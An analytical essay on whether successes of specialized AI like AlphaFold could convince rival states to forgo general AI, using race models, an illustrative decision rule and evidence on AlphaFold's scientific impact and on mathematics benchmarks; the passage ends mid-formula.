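# Using the success of specialized AI to persuade rivals that general AI is unnecessary

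## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some AI systems do one kind of job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, and others can do many. The largest AI companies want to develop the second kind until it can do essentially any mental work that people do, a goal they call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some researchers who think that goal is too dangerous appeal to self-interest. They argue that single-purpose systems, together with other AI that people can keep under control, would provide most of what anyone wants from AI. If they are right, a government or company would lose little by giving up general AI and might do so voluntarily.

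AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, is the standard example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence in seconds. Working out a single structure in the laboratory often takes years, as DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2024), noted in his lecture on sharing the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the program. AlphaFold cannot write a letter or plan a budget. The question is whether the success of a specialized system like this could convince a rival, meaning a state or firm able to build general AI, that it does not need to build it.

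### Specialized, general-purpose, general

The most careful definitions come from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also works with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines a specialized or narrow system as one trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, which must be retrained for anything else. Narrow systems that beat the best people at their task, such as the best chess, Go and poker programs, are "narrow superhuman". A general-purpose model, such as the large language models ChatGPT and Claude, handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't explicitly trained for.

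Aguirre attributes much of the difference to predictability. A chess program may play a move that no grandmaster expected, but all it can do is play chess. A general-purpose model may surprise its makers even in the range of things it can do.

A general-purpose model need not be AGI. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, uses DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's definition of AGI, which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Aguirre's stricter definition requires the system to perform at the level of top human experts and to work without help or oversight. Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly everything. Legg's definition is probably the most relevant to a rival's decision, because a machine that matched ordinary professionals at essentially all cognitive work would already change an economy and an army.

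The term "tool AI" is easily confused with specialized AI, but it covers much more. Tegmark uses it for any AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals, whether or not it is narrow. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, on the grounds that commanders do not want to lose control of their own weapons. Aguirre reaches a similar view using three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many domains) and intelligence (competence at the tasks themselves). He wants nobody to build systems that have all three at a high level. He thinks anything else can be a tool, though he expects systems with two of the three to take serious effort to manage.

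| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Where Aguirre puts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | no | no | yes | tool |
| Self-driving car | yes | no | yes | tool, under close regulation |
| "Oracle" that answers any question but takes no action | no | yes | yes | tool, with great care |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | yes | yes | no | tool, with great care |
| AGI | yes | yes | yes | not to be built for now |

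### Tegmark's plan

Tegmark (2024) set out the proposal in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, just after the Nobel announcement. He was arguing against the "entente" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In this plan, a coalition of democracies takes a lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries, then offers to share the benefits with countries that join its side. Tegmark thought this would guarantee a race with China to build something that neither side could control. He called it a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser.

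Under Tegmark's alternative, each country writes safety standards for AI for its own sake, as it already has for medicines, aircraft and restaurant food. The standards are quantitative. Regulators already expect a jet engine's chance of failure to be below 0.0001 percent per hour of flight, and AI developers would have to offer similar guarantees. Tools that pass go on sale, and Tegmark wants their makers to go "full steam ahead". AGI does not pass, because nobody knows how to control it, so it stays off the market like an unapproved drug. Countries that adopt such standards prosper with tool AI, and their regulators then harmonize their rules, partly so that companies can export more easily. Once the United States and China have each adopted standards on their own, they have a reason to press other countries to do the same, so that no company can escape the rules by moving to a country with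 a weak government.

The comparison with medicines supports this argument only partly. A government that bans an untested drug protects its own citizens and loses nothing if a neighbour allows it, but a government that bans AGI does lose something if the neighbour builds AGI and stays in control of it. Tegmark replies that the neighbour would not stay in control, because AGI is closer than any method for controlling it. A state that believes this already has a reason to stop, whatever tools like AlphaFold can do. The benefits of such tools reduce what the state gives up by stopping. Tegmark says that AGI would at present add little value beyond what tool AI will be able to deliver, and that the world could wait a couple of decades for the rest.

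He mentions the Nobel Prize in one sentence and does not suggest that it would change minds in Beijing. Using specialized systems to persuade rivals is a fairly natural extension of his plan. If states are to choose tools out of self-interest, somebody has to show them that the tools are good enough.

### How much of the claim AlphaFold supports

Aguirre makes the claim about sufficiency at greater length in *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tool AI. He says that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" without AGI, and that people who stop short of it "may lose surprisingly little". He argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial nuclear physicist, because there are plenty of human ones who would do more with better instruments. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this a real loss. But he argues that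 the world can still build AGI later, once somebody has worked out how to do it safely, and may not get a second try if it rushes.

Some of his evidence does concern specialized systems. He points out that many of the most capable AI systems, those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow, and that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model of 2023. Other evidence concerns general ones. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that existing language models, with further refinement but no increase in size, could power twenty or thirty years of remarkable growth. That is a claim about GPT-4 and Claude. Aguirre's proposed legal limit on computation points the same way. He would cap the training of any model at 10^27 operations, and he puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the cap leaves room for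 a general-purpose model with fifty times GPT-4's training computation. (Strict liability would discourage companies from making such a model autonomous as well.)

The tools that Aguirre says would give people almost everything therefore include very strong general-purpose models, and AlphaFold is evidence only for what the narrow tools can do. A rival could accept that evidence and Aguirre's conclusion and still want the best general-purpose model it could build. Neither Aguirre nor Tegmark makes the stronger claim that specialized systems alone would satisfy a rival.

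How far AlphaFold's success extends to other tasks depends on what kind of problem protein folding was. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis names three features that make a problem suitable for today's techniques. First, the solution must lie in an enormous space of possibilities; an average protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes. Second, a system must have enough data, or a good enough simulator, to learn the layout of that space; structural biologists had spent decades determining about 150,000 protein structures. Third, there must be a clear quantity to maximize or minimize, which for a folding protein is its free energy.

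Hassabis thinks that many problems fit. Aguirre says that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, one could probably devise a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. But much of what people ask of general-purpose models isn't well defined. Nobody has a score for a good legal strategy or a well-judged diplomatic cable, for example. Aguirre also notes that even driving, which looks like one task, requires broad knowledge of the world before a car is reliable enough to trust.

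Hassabis's account complicates the case for both sides. Speaking at Stanford in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he would have preferred to build AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, even if it came perhaps ten years later. In the meantime, researchers would have used parts of the work to make specialized systems, "more AlphaFolds", and cured diseases with them. Tegmark wants something similar for the interim. But once chatbots made language models commercially valuable, competition between companies, along with the contest between the United States and China, ended the idea.

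Hassabis also said that there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds by now, because the public has grown suspicious of AI and needs to see unmistakable benefits. On this reading, AlphaFold promotes AI in general, including the AGI that Hassabis is still building. He describes AlphaFold as a specialized system that borrows many ideas from general-purpose ones, which makes it look more like a product of general research than an alternative to it.

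### Fear of losing control as a separate motive

A newer version of the self-interest argument leaves the tools out altogether. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with Aguirre among the co-authors, model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, and then both states suffer. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all). Loss of control costs C, on the same scale. A state that expects its rival to pause will do the same when

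C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × q − 1

Here, s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both adopt the same policy.

For two evenly matched enemies with W = 1 and a low uncertainty of σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. If each trusts the other to hold back, it will do the same once it rates losing control (C) as about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it expects the other to race regardless, the threshold rises to about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues think states' estimates of C are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are reasonable signs of worry, but they are little evidence of whether any government rates C anywhere near 8.9.

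The model does not include specialized AI, and its payoffs treat a pause as a safer route to the same prize rather than as giving it up. It can therefore explain why a frightened state might stop, but it can't be used to predict whether a state that is not very frightened would stop because it had seen good specialized tools. A demonstration would have to persuade that second kind of state by changing what it thinks it would miss by stopping.

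### Five links

Anyone who tries to bring this about is what political scientists call a norm entrepreneur, meaning a person, group or state that tries to get others to accept a new standard of proper conduct. Tegmark is clearly one. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that a month after his essay appeared, he argued for tools over AGI at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He returned a year later and cited AlphaFold among his examples, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary that the organizers produced with AI.

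For a specialized system to talk a rival out of general AI, five things have to hold.

1. The demonstration is impressive. The system must do something that the rival values, and do it well enough to stand out from whatever general-purpose models can do by then.

2. The rival sees a substitute, meaning something that serves the same purpose as general AI, so that having it lowers the demand for general AI. It could just as well see a complement, which makes general AI more useful and so raises the demand, or an early sample of what general AI will bring.

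3. The rival's other motives are weak enough. Aguirre thinks that companies want AGI because it could replace workers outright, and that military leaders fear a lead they could never make up. Better protein structures do nothing about either.

4. The rival trusts the demonstrator. A country that is ahead and recommends stopping invites the suspicion that it wants to stay ahead. In September 2026 the Chinese government dismissed American technology billionaires' calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering, as Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, reported. Tegmark expects Beijing to hold back anyway, because a government so concerned with control would hardly permit a machine it could not control. That is a prediction about China's own fears, and it requires no trust in Americans.

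5. The norm spreads. One capable holdout is enough to revive everybody else's fear of falling behind, so persuading a single rival will not do. Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide independently against superintelligence and then to sign a treaty with strong verification. He doubts that anyone can simply stop a major power from developing a technology it badly wants, and he offers the cloned or genetically engineered super-soldier as a weapon that armies have chosen to leave alone. Tegmark relies on persuasion only as far as Washington and Beijing. After that, in his plan, the two of them do the "strong-arming".

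## What a demonstration has to change in a rival's decision

A government can admire AlphaFold and keep funding general AI. Whether it stops depends on how much it thinks it would lose by stopping, and a demonstration can reduce only some parts of that loss. The rule below separates those parts, using invented numbers for illustration. It is not taken from any published model of the AI race.

### A rule for continuing or stopping

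A rival keeps pursuing general AI if

(G − N) + S + P > C + R

All six quantities are the rival's own expectations, measured on one arbitrary scale.

- G is the benefit of having general AI, from new medicines to faster growth, provided that nothing goes badly wrong.
- N is the benefit of having specialized systems only. G − N is the benefit gap, which the rival gives up by stopping.
- S is strategic value, meaning the power or security that general AI would bring, or the loss from lacking it when others have it.
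- P is status and ambition, such as the prestige of getting there first.
- C is the extra cost of building general AI on top of the specialized systems.
- R is the expected loss from accidents, including loss of control.

R is the rival's own estimate, so an outsider's higher figure does not affect the rival's decision until the rival believes it. Wilkins reported that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, which suggests that it does not accept the Americans' figure, although its public position may differ from its private estimate.

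G cannot fall below N, because a state with general AI can still run AlphaFold. At worst the general system adds nothing, the state goes on using its specialized tools as before, and G equals N. A demonstration can therefore shrink the benefit gap to zero but can never make it negative. (A state that lost control of its general AI could of course end up with much less than N. The rule counts that loss under R.)

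Suppose G is 160, N is 60, S is 40, P is 10, C is 30 and R is 20. The gap between G and N is 100, the reasons to continue add up to 150, and the reasons to stop add up to 50. If a demonstration of a remarkable specialized system leads the rival to raise N by 50, nearly doubling what it expects from such tools, the gap falls to 50. But the reasons to continue still add up to 100, twice the reasons to stop.

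Even that overstates the demonstration's effect, because it assumes that general AI becomes no more useful when specialized tools improve. If G rises by 80 percent as much as N, it goes up by 40, the gap is 90 and the reasons to continue total 140. The demonstration has reduced those reasons by 10, but they had to fall by 100 before the rival would stop.

### Substitutes and complements

The 80 percent depends on whether the specialized system is a substitute for general AI or a complement to it, and the same system can be both. If a rival had assumed that general AI would eventually predict protein structures by itself, AlphaFold gives it early what it expected to get later, so N rises and G stays where it was. This case favours the demonstrator, and it should apply best to rivals who expect general AI to do the most. If a rival instead thinks of general AI as a tireless research scientist,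 G rises along with N, because a scientist gets more done with AlphaFold than without it.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose that governments and research funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying or halting some that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, including substitutes for risky ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the idea to ask how the timing of advanced AI, relative to other technologies, affects the danger. Sandberg, in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, defines a substitute as a technology that achieves the same benefits as a risky one with less risk. He distinguishes substitutes from safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a power station, and from defensive technologies, which limit the harm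 without changing the risky technology.

Solar power is his example of a substitute that people developed on purpose. Each time the total number of solar modules shipped has doubled, the price of a module has dropped by about 20 percent. Sales grew exponentially, so the price fell exponentially, and low-carbon sources are fast becoming competitive with fossil fuels. The case supports the method, but solar power is a much closer substitute for coal than specialized AI is for general AI. A household that switches from coal to solar power gets the same electricity, while a government that takes AlphaFold in place of general AI gets protein structures and has to find other tools for everything else it wanted to do.

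According to Sandberg, the method is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and it fails when the situation is zero-sum or the participants believe it is. General AI seems to meet both conditions when great powers compete for it.

Sandberg recommends work on making powerful AI systems safe and does not propose a substitute for them. He reasons that AI is so desirable, "essentially multiplying human capital indefinitely", that safety methods are the most plausible way to avoid the risk. He adds that confining a system, as factories fence off their robots, works only in certain applications and misses many of the most valuable ones, such as answering open-ended questions. Tegmark and Aguirre would reply that he underrates what controllable tools can do. This is a disagreement about the size of N, which good specialized systems could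 help settle.

Specialized systems can also make general AI cheaper to build, which lowers C. A reader commented on *The Hopium Wars* that tool AI can help people build AI that is not a tool. Tegmark replied that reasonable safety standards would presumably ban an unrestricted assistant and allow more limited ones. That rule is sensible for an assistant that can write any program, but it is harder to apply to a specialized system for designing chips or optimizing code, which would be safe by almost any standard and would still help whoever is training the next general model.

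A demonstration can also affect funding. If a celebrated specialized system attracts investors to a company that also builds general AI, it may hasten the arrival of AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI firms and finds that more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward. The problem worsens as the market grows. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

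### The limit on what a demonstration can do alone

The benefit gap cannot go below zero, so the reasons to continue cannot fall below S + P. A demonstration can succeed by itself only if S + P is smaller than C + R. In the example both sums are 50, so even a demonstration that convinced the rival that general AI would add nothing would leave it indifferent. If S were 41, the rival would continue.

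If something else cuts S from 40 to 10, the rival stops once the gap falls below 30. The gap starts at 100, so N must rise by more than 70 if G stays the same. If G rises by 80 percent of each increase in N, only a fifth of the increase narrows the gap, and N must rise by more than 350.

| Case | G | N | S | Reasons to continue | Reasons to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 160 | 60 | 40 | 150 | 50 | continues |
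| N rises by 50, G unchanged | 160 | 110 | 40 | 100 | 50 | continues |
| N rises by 50, G by 40 | 200 | 110 | 40 | 140 | 50 | continues |
| Perfect demonstration | 160 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 50 | indifferent |
| Low S, no demonstration | 160 | 60 | 10 | 120 | 50 | continues |
| Low S, N rises by 80, G unchanged | 160 | 140 | 10 | 40 | 50 | stops |

S could fall if the rival came to doubt that general AI would win it very much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability in a sudden leap, since other states could keep pace with gradual progress, and undermined an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the case is weaker for AGI. A state might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by being first to develop it,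 and they allow that several superhuman narrow systems might bring similar economic benefits. A rival that accepted all this would have a smaller gap and a lower S.

Specialized systems could also act on S directly, though Tegmark and Aguirre give this little attention. A state with good enough narrow tools for cyber defence or submarine detection would have less to fear from a neighbour's general AI. Sandberg opens his chapter with a rough precedent, the Mohists, a school of philosophers in China's Warring States period. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, and they taught besieged cities how to defend themselves so that aggression would be impractical, though Sandberg does not claim that they ended war.

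The model by Roussel and colleagues helps estimate how much a smaller prize would matter. Its W, the winner's advantage, roughly corresponds to S. In the model, each of two evenly matched enemies will join the other's pause if the harm from losing control is high enough. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves that threshold, to about 0.8. For a state that expects the other to race regardless, the threshold for pausing falls by a third, to 5.9, which is still very high.

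Their formula also shows that the demonstrator's position matters. Take a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning if both states follow the same policy, and keep W at 1. The leader will join a pause as soon as it rates the loss of control at 0.04, practically nothing, because a pause protects its lead. The state that is behind will not join until it rates the loss at about 3.1. If the country showing off its specialized systems is the one in front, it is trying to persuade the party with the most reason to refuse. (Roussel and colleagues call the likely result "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sees its chance.)

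The rival's S also depends on what it expects others to do. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes that others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would do better by racing whatever the others did. If the race is a trust dilemma, S might be 40 for a state that expects to be left behind and 10 for one that can verify that nobody else is building general AI, which it can't do by watching a demonstration of specialized AI.

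### What a success is evidence of

So far, each demonstration has raised N by 50. In practice, a rival has to judge how much it can learn from a success. If the success was equally likely whether or not general AI would add much, it should not change anyone's view on that question.

A useful demonstration produces a result that is more likely if general AI would add little beyond specialized tools than if it would add much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how far such a result should move a rival. Suppose the rival is 70 percent confident that general AI would add much, and the result had a 20 percent chance of occurring if that is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. The probability that the belief is true and the result occurs is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that the belief is false and the result occurs is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.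 After seeing the result, the rival's confidence should fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44 percent.

That is a big change of mind, but it may not change the decision. If the benefit gap is 136 when general AI adds much and 16 when it adds little, the expected gap is 100 at 70 percent confidence, as in the starting example, and about 69 at 44 percent. With S at 40, the reasons to continue then total about 119, against 50 for stopping. No number of further results would be enough, because the gap would never fall below 16 and the rival stops only when it reaches zero. With S at 10, the rival would stop after three such results, provided they were independent.

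AlphaFold is probably much weaker evidence than the result in this example. Protein folding had all the features that Hassabis looks for in a problem, so a specialized system was quite likely to solve it whether or not general AI turns out to add much in diplomacy or business strategy. Suppose the chance of success was 90 percent either way. The rival's confidence then stays at exactly 70 percent. Three more successes on similar problems would also leave it there, and a rival that knows the demonstrator picked the problems has even less reason to change its mind.

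A rival might also read the success as a sign of what AI in general can do. If it starts out 70 percent confident that general AI adds much, and thinks AlphaFold's success was 90 percent likely if that is true and 60 percent likely if general AI adds little, its confidence should rise to about 78 percent. The same success would then have worked against the demonstrator's purpose, even though the rival reasoned correctly.

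Stronger evidence would come from tasks that people expect to need generality. For example, a set of specialized tools might match a team using the best general-purpose model at running a whole drug programme, from choosing the disease to designing the trials. Few people who think that general AI adds much would have predicted that. It would also be far harder to achieve than another AlphaFold, since the 20 percent probability in the example is low because such successes are hard to get when generality matters.

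### Tegmark's answer: a suicide race

Tegmark's argument against racing to AGI does not depend on specialized AI matching AGI's benefits. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied that this would be a suicide race. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he says the first to finish will "ruin it for everyone".

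In terms of the rule, he is arguing that S is negative. If S is −70 and everything else keeps its starting value, the reasons to continue total 100 − 70 + 10 = 40 and the reasons to stop total 50, so the rival stops. This happens even though the gap is still 100 and nobody has demonstrated anything. One could count the same disaster as a larger R instead, but not as both.

With the starting values, the rival stops when S is below −60. The demonstration that raises N by 50 and G by 40 moves this threshold to −50, so a slightly less frightened rival would also stop. If G had not changed, the threshold would have risen to −10. But a rival that expects to keep control has an S of 40 and continues in all three cases, so the decision depends almost entirely on the rival's belief about risk.

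Tegmark made a similar argument in his replies to readers of *The Hopium Wars*. He wrote that he had yet to hear a "but China!" argument that made sense to anyone who believed the race was a suicide race, and that the people who made it usually dismissed the risk of extinction too. When a reader suggested that some people fear permanent authoritarian rule more than extinction, he answered that building AGI would still be crazy without a convincing plan for controlling it. In the meantime, both countries would keep developing stronger tools that they could control, and nuclear deterrence would still remove any incentive to attack.

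Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They start from the assumption driving the race, that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would threaten its maker too. Rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it finished, and whoever ran a successful project would have enough power at home to endanger a democracy. On this argument, a state that believes the case for racing should already see S as much lower than the racers do.

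The main objection to the suicide-race argument is that the disaster may come whether or not a given state joins in. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players that can each deploy AGI first. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to the first to deploy, who has paid a cost I. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

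first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. With π at 0.5 and I at 10, a player deploys when V exceeds 20. Deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 220 if D is 200. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the suicide region, where both players race towards an outcome that each expects to be bad. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20.

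In the illustrative rule, R should therefore include only the risk that the rival adds by taking part. A state might fully accept the danger and still set R close to zero if it is sure that somebody else will build AGI anyway and that its own participation would not change the chance of disaster.

Tan's result does not refute Tegmark's, however, because it depends on π as well as D. If nobody can control AGI, π is close to zero and I/π becomes enormous. At a π of 0.01, V has to exceed 1,000 before anyone deploys, and at zero there is no prize to race for. Tan and Tegmark disagree about whether a state has a real chance of winning safely, and evidence about protein structures has no bearing on that question. Tan assumes that a state does have a chance, even if it is slim, and thinks states will prefer it to certain subjection. Tegmark thinks the chance is negligible.

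Timing may explain some of the other disagreement among the modellers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says his result differs because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and take the opponent's acceleration for granted. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. If Tan is right about the timing, arguments from risk should work better on states that have not yet committed to the race, and so should demonstrations that reduce what those states would miss by staying out.

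Tan's payoffs also suggest a remedy, which is to give the second player a share of the benefits so that the first has less reason to hurry. With a 40 percent share for the second player, the value at which anyone deploys rises from 20 to 100, and with an equal split the rush to be first disappears. A promise to share would change S, and it would have to come from whoever expected to win.

His model also includes a case where more fear makes a rival go faster. A player that considers itself safer than its opponent gains an extra amount by deploying first, equal to D times the difference between their chances of success. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If the player puts its own chance at 55 percent and its opponent's at 50, and D is 200, the premium is 10. The premium alone covers the cost I, so the player would have reason to deploy a system of almost no value to stop the other from deploying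 first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified taking part by the need for somebody more responsible to lead.

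## What specialized systems have achieved, and where general models now match them

AlphaFold earned its reputation at CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Research groups predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have just worked out but not yet published. Nobody can look up the answers, so biologists treat the contest as the standard measure of progress.

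DeepMind entered a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of one atom, while the next best method's was about the width of two. The figures cover 87 protein domains, which are sections that fold more or less independently, and leave out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each.

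Because 87 test cases might overstate a system's accuracy, the team also ran AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after its training data ended. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, higher than on the 87 cases, probably in part because testing whole chains adds the error in how the domains are positioned relative to one another. AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score. Across 10,795 chains, these scores tracked the true accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.76), so biologists have some warning about which parts not to trust.

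DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute then put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* that about 4.5 million people had used the website by November 2025. Even a finished specialized system needs people to keep it current, and they acknowledge that the database had fallen several years behind the main catalogue of protein sequences before that month's update.

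### What biologists did with it

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large effect on science, and two research teams have tried to measure that effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They followed citations from three core AlphaFold 2 papers and compared the scientists who built on them with a baseline of ordinary structural biology, and with scientists who had built on other leading developments in the field, with and without AI. They matched researchers on their earlier careers to make the comparison fairer.

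Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent above the baseline. Their structures were more often unlike any already known, though their resolution was lower. But these researchers published only 2.5 percent more papers, and their laboratories 5.1 percent more, similar to the increases among users of the other leading developments.

The results for medicine are harder to interpret. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but individual researchers who used it saw no such increase. A commentary for the Innovation Growth Lab, the research group behind the study, describes the effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed". Google DeepMind supported the work, and the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the methods.

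Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the whole field from 2017 to 2024. The rate at which laboratories determined structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's predictions came out in July 2021, even though the predictions were almost as accurate as experiments and cost next to nothing. There is also little sign that experimenters moved to the proteins AlphaFold predicts badly, as they would have done if it had taken over the easy cases.

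Instead, they used the predictions to do the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, a common way of determining structures, a computer reconstructs the shape from a pattern, and the usual method needs a rough guess to start from. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, reports that among proteins with no solved relative, the share of structures for which researchers used a starting guess rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period, researchers used a guess from AlphaFold for more than half of these structures.

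The two studies seem to disagree about experimental output. One found that AlphaFold users submitted nearly 50% more structures, and the other found that the total stayed flat. Both can be right if users are a minority, or if the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold were already about to do more. Matching researchers on their past careers reduces this selection problem but can't remove it, because the record doesn't show their plans for the next three years. Hill and Stein's flat total is probably the better guide to the effect on science as a whole.

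Hill and Stein did find a large effect on research into proteins that had no experimentally determined structure before AlphaFold, which made up about 92 percent of a well-studied catalogue. Leaving out work on structures themselves, research on these proteins grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on the proteins that already had a structure. Because the measure is relative, some of the growth may be effort that moved from one group to the other. They found no such shift in early drug development, which they measured using records of experiments in which small molecules bind to proteins.

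They suggest that drug companies wait until basic research has tied a protein to a disease, and that the drug work may still come. A rival that wants cures could draw two lessons from this. Aguirre would presumably say that more biologists with better instruments can do the remaining work. An enthusiast for general AI would answer that nobody has a score for deciding which protein matters or for persuading a company to spend money on it, and that the rival lacks a machine that can do those jobs.

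### What made the problem suitable

AlphaFold learned from the public archive of known protein structures and from the much larger record of protein sequences from different species, which carries indirect information about shape. *Starting at Go*, a review of the field, explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. A program can therefore guess that two positions that change together are neighbours. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained version of the network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained again on the enlarged set.

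AlphaFold's technique is less specialized than its result. It uses a transformer, the same kind of neural network as ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). DeepMind trained it on proteins instead of text, and only the data and the scoring rule were specific to the problem.

Other fields have similar problems. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson mention specialized models for weather forecasting (MetNet) and material properties (GNoME). Weather fits Hassabis's description well, since forecasters have long records of measurements and can check every forecast against what happened. Like Hassabis, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson stress the importance of a clear problem and existing data, but they could not rule out "streetlight effects", in which scientists concentrate on questions that suit AI.

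Mathematics may fit Hassabis's description better than any other field, because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can check it. If specialized systems could remain competitive with general ones in any field, mathematics was a good candidate.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Decoder, it trained on millions of problems by searching for steps that Lean would accept, and each proof it found improved the language model that guided the next search. AlphaGeometry 2 did only geometry, and had solved 83 percent of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years.

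AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points. One of the four was a problem that only five human contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours (Google DeepMind, 2024).

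A year later a general-purpose model did better. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, had solved five of the six problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score. Gemini read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the time allowed to students. OpenAI's model also solved five. According to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, both companies had used general-purpose reasoning models. Google had trained Gemini further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions, so its preparation was partly specialized.

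In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had achieved perfect scores of 42 points, The Standard reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu, best known for a social media app, described its model as a large language model. Two years earlier, DeepMind's specialized systems had made news with 28 points.

By then general models had moved on to research. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Put n points on a flat sheet and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. The best arrangement anyone knew, a carefully scaled grid, gives about

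n^(1 + C/log log n)

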